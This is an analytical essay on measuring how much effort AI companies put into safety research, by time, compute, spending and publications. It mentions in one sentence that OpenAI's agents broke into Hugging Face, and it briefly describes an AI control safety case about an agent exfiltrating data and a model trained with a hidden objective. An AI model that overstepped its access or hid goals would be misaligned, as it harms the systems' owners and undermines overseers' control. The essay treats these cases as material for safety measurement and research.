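Departures from one company don't necessarily shrink the field. Schulman joined Anthropic, as had Jan Leike, the former co-leader of Superalignment. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in distress, later joined Leike's team at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Such moves lower OpenAI's headcount and raise Anthropic's by the same amount. They may still matter for safety if the company losing people has the models that most need the work.

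Changes at OpenAI in 2026 have made its safety staff even harder to count. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and that senior members had moved to other teams to handle areas such as cyber and biological threats. OpenAI disputed that it had disbanded the team, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the team still existed, with research leaders for different risks reporting to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Both accounts could describe much the same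 arrangement, but a count by team could show a large drop or no change depending on which one we accept. Neither account gives the number of people doing the work.

### Why researcher time is worth measuring

Researcher time covers every kind of safety work. A person who spends a year on a mathematical proof may use almost no compute but still adds one FTE, the same as a person who spends the year running large experiments.

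Experienced researchers' time is also scarce. A company can buy more chips if it has the money and its suppliers can deliver, but people need years to learn to choose good research problems and supervise others. When a company assigns an experienced researcher to safety, it gives up the capability research they could have done instead. A high share of researcher time spent on safety is therefore some evidence that the company takes safety seriously, as is a high share of compute when customers are waiting for chips.

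Another advantage is that researchers know what they work on. If a company claimed to have 300 safety researchers but had only 100, many of its employees would notice, and some might say so after leaving. Kokotajlo, for example, spoke about the departures from OpenAI after he left.

### Objections to counting hours

An hour of one person's research can be worth far more than an hour of another's. Olson notes that a core team of about a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's prize-winning work on protein folding. Safety researchers' output also varies widely. McAleese looked at six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, and found that the number of people who had written x posts was roughly 80 ÷ x^2.3. That gives about 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three.

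McAleese points out that if a field doubles in size and keeps the same mix of prolific and less prolific researchers, its total output doubles too. FTE can therefore track changes in effort as long as the mix stays about the same. But the FTE count would stay the same if a company replaced its most experienced safety researchers with an equal number of new graduates. A breakdown by seniority would show this change, though seniority is only a rough guide to the value of someone's work.

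Counting safety researchers by job title can produce a number that is too low or too high. Many AI companies give researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff", so a count by title would miss those who work on safety. A company could also put the word "safety" in more titles without changing anyone's duties. Classifying people by what they do avoids both problems. CSET's work suggests that software can do some of this sorting from job descriptions, but a company would get more accurate results by asking its staff and letting an outside auditor interview a sample of them.

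Some engineers support both safety and capability research, so a company has to divide their time between the two. Suppose a company has 30 capability researchers, 10 safety researchers and 10 engineers who maintain the systems they all use. If it divides the engineers by the number of researchers they support, safety gets 2.5 engineers and its time share is 25%. If it divides them by compute, and safety uses 4% of the compute, safety gets 0.4 of an engineer and its time share is 20.8%. The difference is noticeable, but the measure is still useful. The company should state which rule it used and keep to it, so that a change in the rule doesn't look like a change in effort.

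Researcher time is harder to record than compute because computing jobs leave logs, while a researcher may work out a safety argument on a walk or during a meeting about something else. Time-tracking software would not help much. Researchers can still estimate how they divided the past month, and the estimates don't have to be exact. If 80 of a company's 100 researchers work either entirely on safety or not on it at all, only the other 20 need to estimate. Even if all 20 overstate their safety work by 20 percentage points, the company's estimated share of researcher time spent on safety rises by only 4 points. A 4-point error would be serious if the true share were 5%, but not if it were 30%.

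Finally, a researcher without enough compute may get little done. A headcount of OpenAI's Superalignment team would have shown plenty of skilled staff but not the shortage of compute that Kahn's sources described. How much this matters depends on the work, because a shortage that stops a training experiment may not affect someone writing a proof. A company's FTE figures would be easier to interpret if it also reported how many of its safety researchers need large amounts of compute and whether they are getting it.

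## Design work and why compute measures undercount it

Design work is research whose main input is thought. In AI safety, it includes framing problems, describing how a system could cause harm (a threat model), developing theory, designing evaluations, and writing documents that explain how a model should behave or why a system is safe enough to use. It may lead to large experiments, but other people often run them, sometimes years later.

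### What design work takes

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which explains in more than 20,000 words how the model should behave and why. A small group led by the philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of it. Deciding when Claude should refuse an instruction takes argument and rewriting but hardly any compute. Training Claude with the document does take compute, but it would take about the same amount if the document had been written carelessly.

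A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and three colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside a company and might try to smuggle out secret data. The paper breaks the overall safety claim into smaller claims and describes what evidence would support each one. A company that wanted to use the argument would need compute to collect that evidence, because it would have to test its safeguards against a model doing its best to steal data. Writing the argument needed very little compute, because there was no real agent to test.

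Theoretical work can need even less compute. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published Eliciting Latent Knowledge, an agenda by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. The system may know that a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, but a person watching the screen would see nothing wrong. The problem is how to train the system to report the theft. Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed one training method after another and looked for a situation in which each would fail, without running experiments. In early 2022 the centre offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, so outsiders also put a good deal of thought into the problem.

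Designing an evaluation usually takes some compute as well as thought. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, built RE-Bench to compare AI agents with human experts at research engineering, a skill that could help AI systems speed up their own development. METR had to invent seven tasks that were difficult, fair and hard to cheat on. It then recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The attempts took 568 hours in total, about a third of one person's working year, not counting the designers' time. Each task runs on eight chips at most, so the attempts used no more than about 4,500 chip-hours.

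Policy research can take even fewer resources. Gan worked alone, with help from Claude, on his model of how an AI company should divide its compute, and the model is small enough to run in a web browser. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several ways for the US government to slow AI development. The group spent "the better part of a week" working them out.

### Safety research that needs many chips

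Other safety research can't begin without a lot of compute. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 small networks that split a language model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. The paper has ten authors. The company said that training the networks took about 15% of the compute it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the networks help to explain. Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters and learned from 8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 4.3 × 10²³ operations for its training, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². At the chip speed assumed earlier, training Gemma Scope would take about 45,000 chip-hours.

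Another compute-heavy method is to train a model with a planted flaw and see whether investigators can find it. Chan and colleagues cite research in which one group gives a language model a hidden objective and other groups try to detect it. Anthropic ran such an exercise and published the results in 2025. Three of the four investigating teams found the objective. Researchers must train the flawed model before anyone can investigate it, and each new kind of flaw needs more training.

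The AI Futures Project also points out that some safety research agendas need large amounts of compute, either to study a problem in advance or to improve monitoring while a model is in use. So we can't assume that safety research in general needs little compute.

Compute intensity, the compute used per researcher-year, lets us compare these projects. If Gemma Scope took its ten authors half a year each, it used about 9,000 chip-hours per researcher-year. Work on the diamond problem used close to zero. Capability research can be much more compute-intensive. Training the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, nearly a hundred times as many as Gemma Scope. Even if 200 people worked on that model for a full year, it would use 22,000 chip-hours per researcher-year.

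### The argument for an undercount

The argument that compute measures undercount safety research has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Kinds of research differ in compute intensity.
2. A compute share counts each kind of research in proportion to its intensity.
3. Safety research is on average less compute-intensive than capability research.
4. Therefore, safety's share of compute is smaller than its share of research effort.

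The examples leave little doubt that compute use per researcher varies between kinds of work. A compute share necessarily gives more weight to work that uses more compute per researcher. If a designer uses 0.1 units of compute a year and an experimenter uses 5, the experimenter adds fifty times as much to the total.

Compute is the right measure for some purposes. A critic who wants to know how many scarce chips a company gives up for safety should count chips, and design work uses very few. Compute measures undercount design work only if "effort" means people's working time. That is a reasonable definition, since people do the research, but a company that pays for both chips and people could fairly object that working time leaves out much of what its safety research costs.

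Anthropic itself warns that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), the company attributed 6% of research compute to safety, which covers work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. All three involve design work, but writing a constitution or inventing a test uses so little compute that it would add almost nothing to the 6%.

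Some of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose have the same limitation. They would divide a company's compute among evaluation, experiments, several stages of training, internal use of AI systems, and service to customers. All of these run on chips, so the breakdown would not count the work of writing a threat model. The paper also lists the size of a researcher's compute budget as a possible proxy for performance. By that measure, the main author of Claude's constitution might rank below a junior engineer running a large experiment.

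Gan's model allows for low-compute research. He finds that when much safety progress happens without dedicated compute, extra safety compute helps relatively little, while slowing capability research gives the rest of safety research more time. This result follows from an assumption he varies and is not an estimate of how much progress actually happens without compute.

### The formula

We can calculate the size of the undercount from two numbers. Let *h* be safety's share of researcher time, and let *r* be the compute intensity of safety research divided by that of capability research. Suppose a company has *N* researchers and each capability researcher uses *k* units of compute a year. Safety research then uses *hN* × *rk* units and capability research uses (1 − *h*)*N* × *k*. When we divide safety's compute by the total, *N* and *k* cancel out, leaving safety's compute share, *c*:

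c = hr ÷ (hr + 1 − h).

The compute share equals the time share when *r* is 1, is smaller when *r* is below 1, and is larger when *r* is above 1. The absolute amount of compute makes no difference, so a company could double everyone's chips without changing either share.

Now take a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, 150 of whom work on safety. Each capability researcher uses 5 units of compute a year. The safety researchers average 1 unit, so *r* is 0.2. Safety's time share is 15%, but its compute share is

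0.15 × 0.2 ÷ (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85) = 3.4%.

The average of 1 unit hides a wide spread. Of the 150 safety researchers, 100 do design work and use 0.1 units each, or 10 units in all. The other 50 run experiments and use 2.8 units each, or 140 in all. The 850 capability researchers use 4,250 units. Two changes to this laboratory show how differently the measures can react:

| | Safety researchers | Safety compute | Time share | Compute share |
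|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 150 | 150 | 15% | 3.4% |
| All 100 designers leave | 50 | 140 | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Nobody leaves, and one 150-unit experiment is added | 150 | 300 | 15% | 6.6% |

If the laboratory lost everyone who writes its threat models, specifications and safety cases, its compute share would fall by 0.2 percentage points, which an outsider would probably attribute to an ordinary change in the timing of experiments. Running one large experiment would almost double the share without any new hires. The experiment might be worth running, but the increase would not mean that the laboratory had doubled its safety effort in any other sense.

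Good design can even lower safety's share of compute. Suppose the designers find a way to answer a question without running an experiment that would have used 40 of the 150 units. Safety's share falls to 2.5%, though the laboratory has learned just as much.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. OpenAI had hired people and existing researchers had moved into the area, especially after July, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If our invented laboratory increased its safety staff by 77%, it would hire about 115 people. Safety's share of its compute would rise from 3.4% to 3.7% if they all did design work, or to 10% if they all ran experiments. The rise in workweeks alone doesn't show which of these is closer to what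 happened at OpenAI.

Time-tracking software can also undercount design work because, as Chan and colleagues note, it may miss thinking that people do away from the office. If it missed a fifth of the designers' time and nobody else's, the laboratory's time share would be 13.3% instead of 15%. That error is much smaller than the gap between 15% and 3.4%.

### Is safety research really less compute-intensive?

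A large amount of design work in safety research doesn't by itself show that compute measures undercount it, because capability research includes design work too. Chan and colleagues divide both kinds of research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An engineer developing a better way to train models may spend weeks working out the idea before using any compute. If two-thirds of capability researchers did design work, and the rest ran experiments of the same size as the safety team's, *r* would be 1 and there would be no undercount.

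In the invented laboratory, *r* is low for two reasons. Most safety researchers do design work, and those who run experiments use less compute than the average capability researcher (2.8 units against 5). If all 150 safety researchers ran experiments at 2.8 units each, their compute share would be 9%, so the smaller experiments account for the drop from 15% to 9%, and the design work accounts for the rest, from 9% to 3.4%. A real company could have just one of these causes.

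Capability researchers often need to test whether an improvement still works at large scale, since that is where the company will use it. Safety researchers can sometimes use less compute by studying a failure in a small model or examining one that has already been trained. But these tendencies have many exceptions. Building software that helps a model use other programs is capability research, yet it may need few chips. A safety researcher may need a great many to study a dangerous behavior that appears only in the largest models.

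Safety's share of compute also depends on whether the training runs that produce finished models count as capability research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024. If the same ratio holds within the 4,250 units that our laboratory uses for capability research, excluding the training runs leaves about 1,060 units, or 1.25 per capability researcher. That raises *r* from 0.2 to 0.8 and safety's compute share from 3.4% to 12.4%, not far below its 15% share of researcher time.

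Much of the undercount may come from including a few enormous training runs in the denominator, which a company could avoid by reporting those runs separately. It is uncertain how much difference this would make, because Epoch's estimate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments is hard to reconcile with the ratio from The Information.

With both shares for the same company and period, we could calculate *r* directly:

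r = c(1 − h) ÷ (h(1 − c)).

No company seems to have published both. Anthropic has published a compute share of 6%, which is compatible with very different time shares:

| If safety's relative intensity (r) is | A compute share of 6% implies a time share of |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 3% |

Glass.ai counted the safety staff at four companies. If half of those companies' employees were researchers, the count implies a time share of 6.8%, the nearest available figure. With Anthropic's 6% compute share, this gives an *r* of about 0.9, which would mean almost no undercount. But the companies said the counts were too low, and if Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the time share would be 13.6% and *r* would be about 0.4. The calculation also mixes one company's compute with four companies' staff and relies on a guess about how many employees are researchers.

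Safety research therefore seems likely to be less compute-intensive than capability research at the large companies, but this has not been established. The case is much stronger for particular kinds of safety research. For example, whatever the average compute intensity of safety research, you can tell almost nothing from a compute share about how many people are working on safety cases.

### Low need or short supply?

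A low compute share may also result from a company giving its safety researchers few chips. The researchers will choose projects that need few chips, and after a year or two their work may look as though it never needed more. The company could then cite the low share as evidence that safety research is mostly a matter of thinking, even though its own restriction caused it.

The objection matters because a team could have an *r* of 0.2 either because it does theoretical work that needs little compute or because it wants to run experiments and can't get the compute. Senior executives at OpenAI reportedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute, so that team would have had a low intensity for reasons that had little to do with the nature of its work.

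Suppose the 50 experimenters in our laboratory had good uses for 10 units each but received only 2.8. If everyone got the compute they wanted, the experimenters and designers would together use 510 units, and safety's compute share would be 10.7%. The undercount would then account for the gap between 15% and 10.7%, and a shortage of chips would account for the gap between 10.7% and 3.4%. The designers would already have had nearly all the compute they needed. So a company can have both design work that needs little compute and experiments that don't get enough.

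Records of refused requests are the most direct way to tell whether safety teams use little compute because their work needs little or because they were denied more. A company could add up the compute that safety teams requested and did not receive, then compare their refusal rate with that of capability teams. Most teams would like more chips, so if the company turns down 40% of requests from both groups, the cause is a general shortage rather than a bias against safety work. Refusal rates can still mislead. People stop asking when they expect to hear no, which lowers the rate, and some ask for twice what they need because they expect to get half, which raises it.

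A safety team that leaves a third of its chip-hours idle every month is probably not short of compute, unless the chips aren't available in the form it needs. For example, a team may have plenty of chip-hours spread over a month but never be able to use 1,000 chips at once, and some experiments can't be split into smaller runs.

The best test of whether safety researchers are held back by a lack of compute would be to give them more and watch what they do. A company could pick half of its safety teams at random and double their compute for three months. The old allocation was probably holding them back if they immediately ran experiments they had already planned, but probably not if they left the extra chips idle or repeated old experiments with minor changes. Someone would still need to judge the results, because nearly any team can find something to do with extra chips. Three months might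 also be too short for people who had planned their research around having little compute and would need to learn how to run large experiments.

Surveys could also help measure how much researchers value compute relative to colleagues. OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their best AI coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. This suggests that they valued compute somewhat more than colleagues, though hypothetical questions are a weak guide to what people would actually choose. A company could ask its safety and capability teams how many hires they would give up for a 10% increase in compute. If the safety experimenters offered far more hires than the capability researchers did, that would be good evidence that they were short of compute.

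### Can thought replace compute?

The harm from a compute shortage depends on whether researchers can make up for it with more or better thinking. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies change their ratio of compute to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a company can replace one with the other fairly easily. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

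Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research to find out whether AI systems that do research could improve themselves faster and faster without extra chips, or whether a shortage of compute would stop them. They note that both outcomes are plausible. More careful researchers can choose better experiments and run smaller ones, but eventually someone has to test the ideas, and some tests need a lot of compute.

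They modelled research effort as

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ sets the weight of compute. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will buy more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The strength of that response gives σ. Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

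In their basic model, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and labour looked like good substitutes. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per researcher. The other model replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, and σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). In theory, σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that experiments and labour are perfect complements.

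The results differ because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one experiment near their scale rose faster than wages. When compute is measured in such experiments, companies were spending more on the input whose price was rising, as we would expect if they couldn't do without it.

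Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and a safety team loses four-fifths of its compute but none of its people. If σ is 2.58, the team's research effort falls to about 54% of its original level, and the company could restore it by expanding the staff to 2.2 times its original size. If σ is zero, effort falls to 20%, and hiring more researchers would not raise it.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of near-frontier experiments, which could badly distort the second estimate. Their headcounts also include non-research staff. And they treat all research labour as alike, so we can't use their results to determine whether safety research differs from capability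 research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI systems and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks. The distinction is useful for safety research because a team may have plenty of one kind of compute and none of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that compute for experiments could strongly complement labour, but its model covers only how AI labour replaces human labour.

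More recently, METR spent several months studying how much AI systems speed up research at Anthropic. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to research done by AI systems and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This fits the view that extra labour, even from machines, is useful without a matching increase in chips. But Anthropic's spending on compute quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, so the chips were increasing too, and the company redacted METR's detailed analysis of bottlenecks.

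σ probably varies with the research question. If a failure also occurs in small models, a clever researcher can study it there, and thought can replace a good deal of compute. If it appears only in the largest models, researchers need access to experiments at that scale. Writing a constitution or developing a theoretical argument takes so little compute that σ hardly matters, at least while people do the thinking, because AI systems would need compute for that too.

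If compute and labour are substitutes, either measure alone could make a healthy safety team look neglected, because a team with a low compute share may have many good researchers and a team with a low time share may have many chips. If they are complements, a neglected team could look healthy on either measure alone. For example, our laboratory could hire 50 more experimenters without giving them any chips, which would raise its time share from 15% to 19% without increasing the number of experiments. It could also give its safety team a large block of chips but nobody to design the experiments, and its compute share would still rise once the chips were in use.

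## Spending: wages and compute in one unit

Researchers and chips have no common physical unit, but both cost money, so a company can add them up in dollars:

spending share = money spent on safety research ÷ money spent on all research.

Total spending includes wages, compute and smaller costs such as data and offices. It therefore includes both a philosopher's year of writing, which adds very little to a share of compute, and the chips an experimenter uses, which a share of researcher time leaves out.

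Adding inputs in dollars weights them by their prices. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year and a unit of compute costs $1 million, one unit counts as much as two researchers working for a year. Treating the total as effort therefore assumes that a dollar of wages and a dollar of compute represent equal effort. Economists could defend this assumption for a company that freely chooses how to divide its budget, since it would shift money between researchers and compute until the last dollar bought as much research either way. But the equality holds only for the last dollar, and research teams often can't choose how their budget is divided. If OpenAI's Superalignment team was as short of compute as Kahn's sources said, another dollar of compute would have helped it more than another dollar of wages.

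### An average of the other two shares

Suppose all researchers earn the same and research has no costs except wages and compute. Let *q* be the capital share, the fraction of research spending that goes on compute. Wages are then 1 − *q* of spending, and safety gets its time share, *h*, of them. It also gets its compute share, *c*, of the rest. The spending share, *s*, is

s = (1 − q)h + qc.

This is a weighted average of the time share and the compute share, and the weight on compute is the capital share. (If pay differs, *h* has to be safety's share of the wage bill instead.)

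In our invented laboratory, we price a researcher at $0.5 million and a unit of compute at $1 million. The 150 safety researchers cost $75 million and their 150 units of compute cost $150 million, for a total of $225 million. The 850 capability researchers cost $425 million and their 4,250 units cost $4,250 million. Safety gets 4.6% of the combined $4,900 million.

That is much closer to the compute share of 3.4% than to the time share of 15%, because compute takes 90% of the budget. Rearranging the formula shows how much of the undercount survives:

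h − s = q(h − c).

The gap between the time share and the spending share equals the capital share times the gap between the time share and the compute share. If the capital share is 90%, measuring spending instead of compute removes only a tenth of the undercount.

If all 100 designers leave, the spending share falls by about a quarter, from 4.6% to 3.4%. The compute share barely changes, while the time share falls by nearly two-thirds. If the designers stay and the laboratory adds one 150-unit experiment, the spending share rises from 4.6% to 7.4%.

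### How much of research spending is compute?

Real companies seem to spend less of their research money on compute than our laboratory does. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. But that spending includes the chips used to serve customers, and the capital share should count only research compute.

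Epoch AI took separate figures for research compute and staff from the documents MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public. For Anthropic, R&D World reports $9.74 billion in research and development spending in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of compute went to training, research and internal use. The last column of the table applies each capital share to our laboratory's time share of 15% and compute share of 3.4%.

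| | Research compute | Other costs counted | Capital share | Our laboratory's spending share would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% | 6.3% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% | 6.7% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | At most $3.81 billion | At least 61% | At most 7.9% |

The capital shares for the Chinese companies are probably too low, because the staff costs include employees outside research. Even uncorrected, the three figures imply that a spending share would leave between 61% and 75% of the undercount in place.

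Outsiders find the compute bill easier to estimate than the other costs. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's 2025 costs were $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion for compute, and warned that the estimate was somewhat speculative. The company's prospectus later gave total costs of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Epoch's compute estimate was only 7% too low, but the other costs were nearly twice what it had estimated. As a result, compute made up 58% of the total rather than the 70% implied by Epoch's estimates.

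### The call for one-third

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked large technology companies and public research funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to a list of research problems and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, describes this amount as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

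Bengio and colleagues support the call by arguing that developers can't solve safety problems just by training bigger models with more computing power, that some of these problems may need leaps of progress, and that few people have worked on many of them. These are good reasons to spend much more, but they don't explain why the right amount is a third, and the paper doesn't derive that figure from an estimate of the work needed.

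The paper also doesn't define the "AI R&D budget". Our laboratory's safety share is 4.6% if the budget includes the training runs that produce finished models, and about 13% if we exclude them using the ratio of training to research compute from the previous section. "Comparable" is unclear too. If safety gets a third and capability gets the rest, capability gets twice as much. The two could be equal only if the last third went to something else, such as product development, and the paper doesn't mention a third category.

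The paper's broad list of research problems covers honesty, robustness, interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations, but also reducing bias, taking the values of many populations into account, and defending society against cyberattacks and influence operations that use AI. A large technology company could count its spam filters as work on that last problem. The paper has no rule for work that serves both safety and capability, and it sets no date for reaching the target. It also suggests that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. A government that promises a $100 million prize spends nothing until somebody wins it, so it's unclear when that money would count towards the one-third target.

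Gan lists the call alongside OpenAI's 20% pledge as a commitment of compute, but the call is for a third of the budget, which covers wages as well as compute. To spend a third of its $4,900 million budget on safety, our laboratory would have to move about $1,410 million from capability work. That would pay for 1,410 more units of compute, or for about 2,350 more designers with their small compute budgets. The laboratory has only 1,000 researchers, so it would probably buy the compute, and the share of researcher time spent on safety might not change.

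The formula also shows roughly how far a company is from the target. Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of July 2026. If compute was 61% of its research spending, about 76% of the non-compute spending would have had to go to safety for safety to reach a third of the total. Anthropic counts doubtful cases as capability, so the share needed may be lower, but it would still be very high.

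### What a dollar buys

A spending share can change because prices change, even if the work stays the same, most clearly when pay changes. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in its latest reported quarter, three and a half times as much as a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). With about 5,300 employees, that comes to $322,000 per person for the quarter, or nearly $1.3 million a year. If our laboratory paid its researchers that much, its spending share would rise from 4.6% to about 6% for the same amount of safety research.

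TechRadar reports that stock made up nearly two-thirds of the quarterly total, which also includes bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. The value of stock depends on what investors think the company is worth, so a safety team could appear to be making more effort just because investors had become more enthusiastic about the company's products. If a company left stock out, its reported labour costs could shrink to about a third. Epoch AI includes stock in its spending figures, and anyone who compares companies has to check that the figures for all of them include it.

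High pay carries some information about effort because the wage bill, unlike a headcount, falls when new graduates replace experienced researchers. But pay differences between employers distort the measure. A researcher who moves from a company to a nonprofit for a quarter of the pay counts for a quarter as much measured effort as before, even if they continue the same project.

Falling chip prices have a similar effect. Bengio and colleagues report that AI chips have become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, which would roughly halve the price of a unit of compute in two years. If our laboratory repeated the same work with compute at half the price, safety would get $150 million out of $2,700 million. Its share would rise to 5.6%, while the money spent on it would fall by a third.

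A company that owns its chips can charge its teams either what the chips cost to buy and run or what a customer would pay to rent them. Suppose the market rate is $2 million a unit, twice our laboratory's cost. Using the market rate raises the laboratory's safety spending from $225 million to $375 million but lowers the safety share from 4.6% to 4.0%. A company could therefore choose market rates to announce a larger sum, or cost to announce a larger share.

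Companies that rent chips have less freedom in how they price their compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024, so its cloud bills give a fairly complete record of what its compute cost. But rental prices also vary. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds the capacity it has bought in advance, and short-term compute typically costs more per unit. If both kinds go into a shared pool, someone has to decide which price to assign to a safety experiment. Some suppliers also invest in their customers, and may agree to prices that an unrelated customer couldn't get. Amazon, for example, sells Anthropic computing capacity and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026).

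Donated compute may not appear in a group's accounts. Suppose a university group pays $1 million in wages and a cloud company lets it use $2 million worth of chips for free. The group's accounts may show only $1 million, though its research used $3 million worth of labor and compute. If the university records the gift at market value and the cloud company also reports it as safety funding, adding their figures counts the gift twice.

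### Safety funding and all AI investment

Estimates of spending across the whole field have the same problems with prices, and they also risk leaving out some of the spending. One way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of people by the cost of employing them. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, including both technical and non-technical staff. Excluding compute, they would cost $275 million a year at an assumed $250,000 each, or $1.4 billion at Anthropic's average cost per employee.

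Another way is to add up grants from foundations and governments. This works well for nonprofits and universities, which depend on grants, but it misses what companies spend on their own safety research, which could be a lot. If all of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 counted as research, and 6% of it went to safety as in the July week, the company spent about $360 million on safety compute in those six months. Grant totals can also be uneven from year to year, because a funder may record all of a three-year grant in the year it is awarded.

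People who want to show that safety research is neglected sometimes divide total philanthropic grants by all investment in AI. The result will be tiny, but it compares one kind of funder's spending on research with the whole industry's spending for every purpose. Most investment in AI pays for chips and data centres, and many of these serve customers. Serving paying customers accounted for up to 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Frontier developers are also only part of the industry, and Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* argues that they probably use less than half of the world's AI chips.

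A single company's headline figures can be just as misleading. Reuters reports that Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in the coming years, about 70 times what it spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025. That sum covers much more than a year, so it is a poor denominator for one year's safety spending. The company's net loss is also a poor denominator. TheWrap reports a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but roughly $72.4 billion of it came from largely non-cash accounting adjustments, and the operating loss was $693 million.

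A fair ratio would divide all spending on safety research, whoever paid for it, by all spending on AI research in the same year. Suppose foundations give $150 million to safety research, governments give $100 million and companies spend $1,250 million, while total AI investment is $500 billion, of which $50 billion is for research. The philanthropic ratio, which divides foundation giving by total AI investment, is then 0.03%, and the fair ratio is 3%. Safety's share is small by either measure, but the philanthropic ratio makes it look a hundred times smaller.

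## Counting papers and other results

A company's accounts and payroll are private, but its papers are on its website. Anyone who has a list of publications and a rule for sorting them can calculate

publication share = safety publications ÷ all publications,

and anyone else can check the result. No company has to cooperate, which makes this the easiest measure for outsiders to use.

### What the companies publish

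*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) applied this measure to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He gave only the titles to Gemini Flash, a Google language model, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded each safety probability to 0 or 1, so a title at 60% counted as a full safety publication. For each company, he fitted a line made of straight segments (a spline) to estimate the probability that a publication was about safety at any given time.

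Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. This surprised Finke, because people who follow AI safety usually rank Anthropic first. He suggests that someone judging by current output alone might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally.

The fall at Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean that it did less safety research. Finke says the company may have begun to publish more about its products, which would lower the share even if the number of safety posts stayed the same. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not searched. Finke agreed to include them in a second version.

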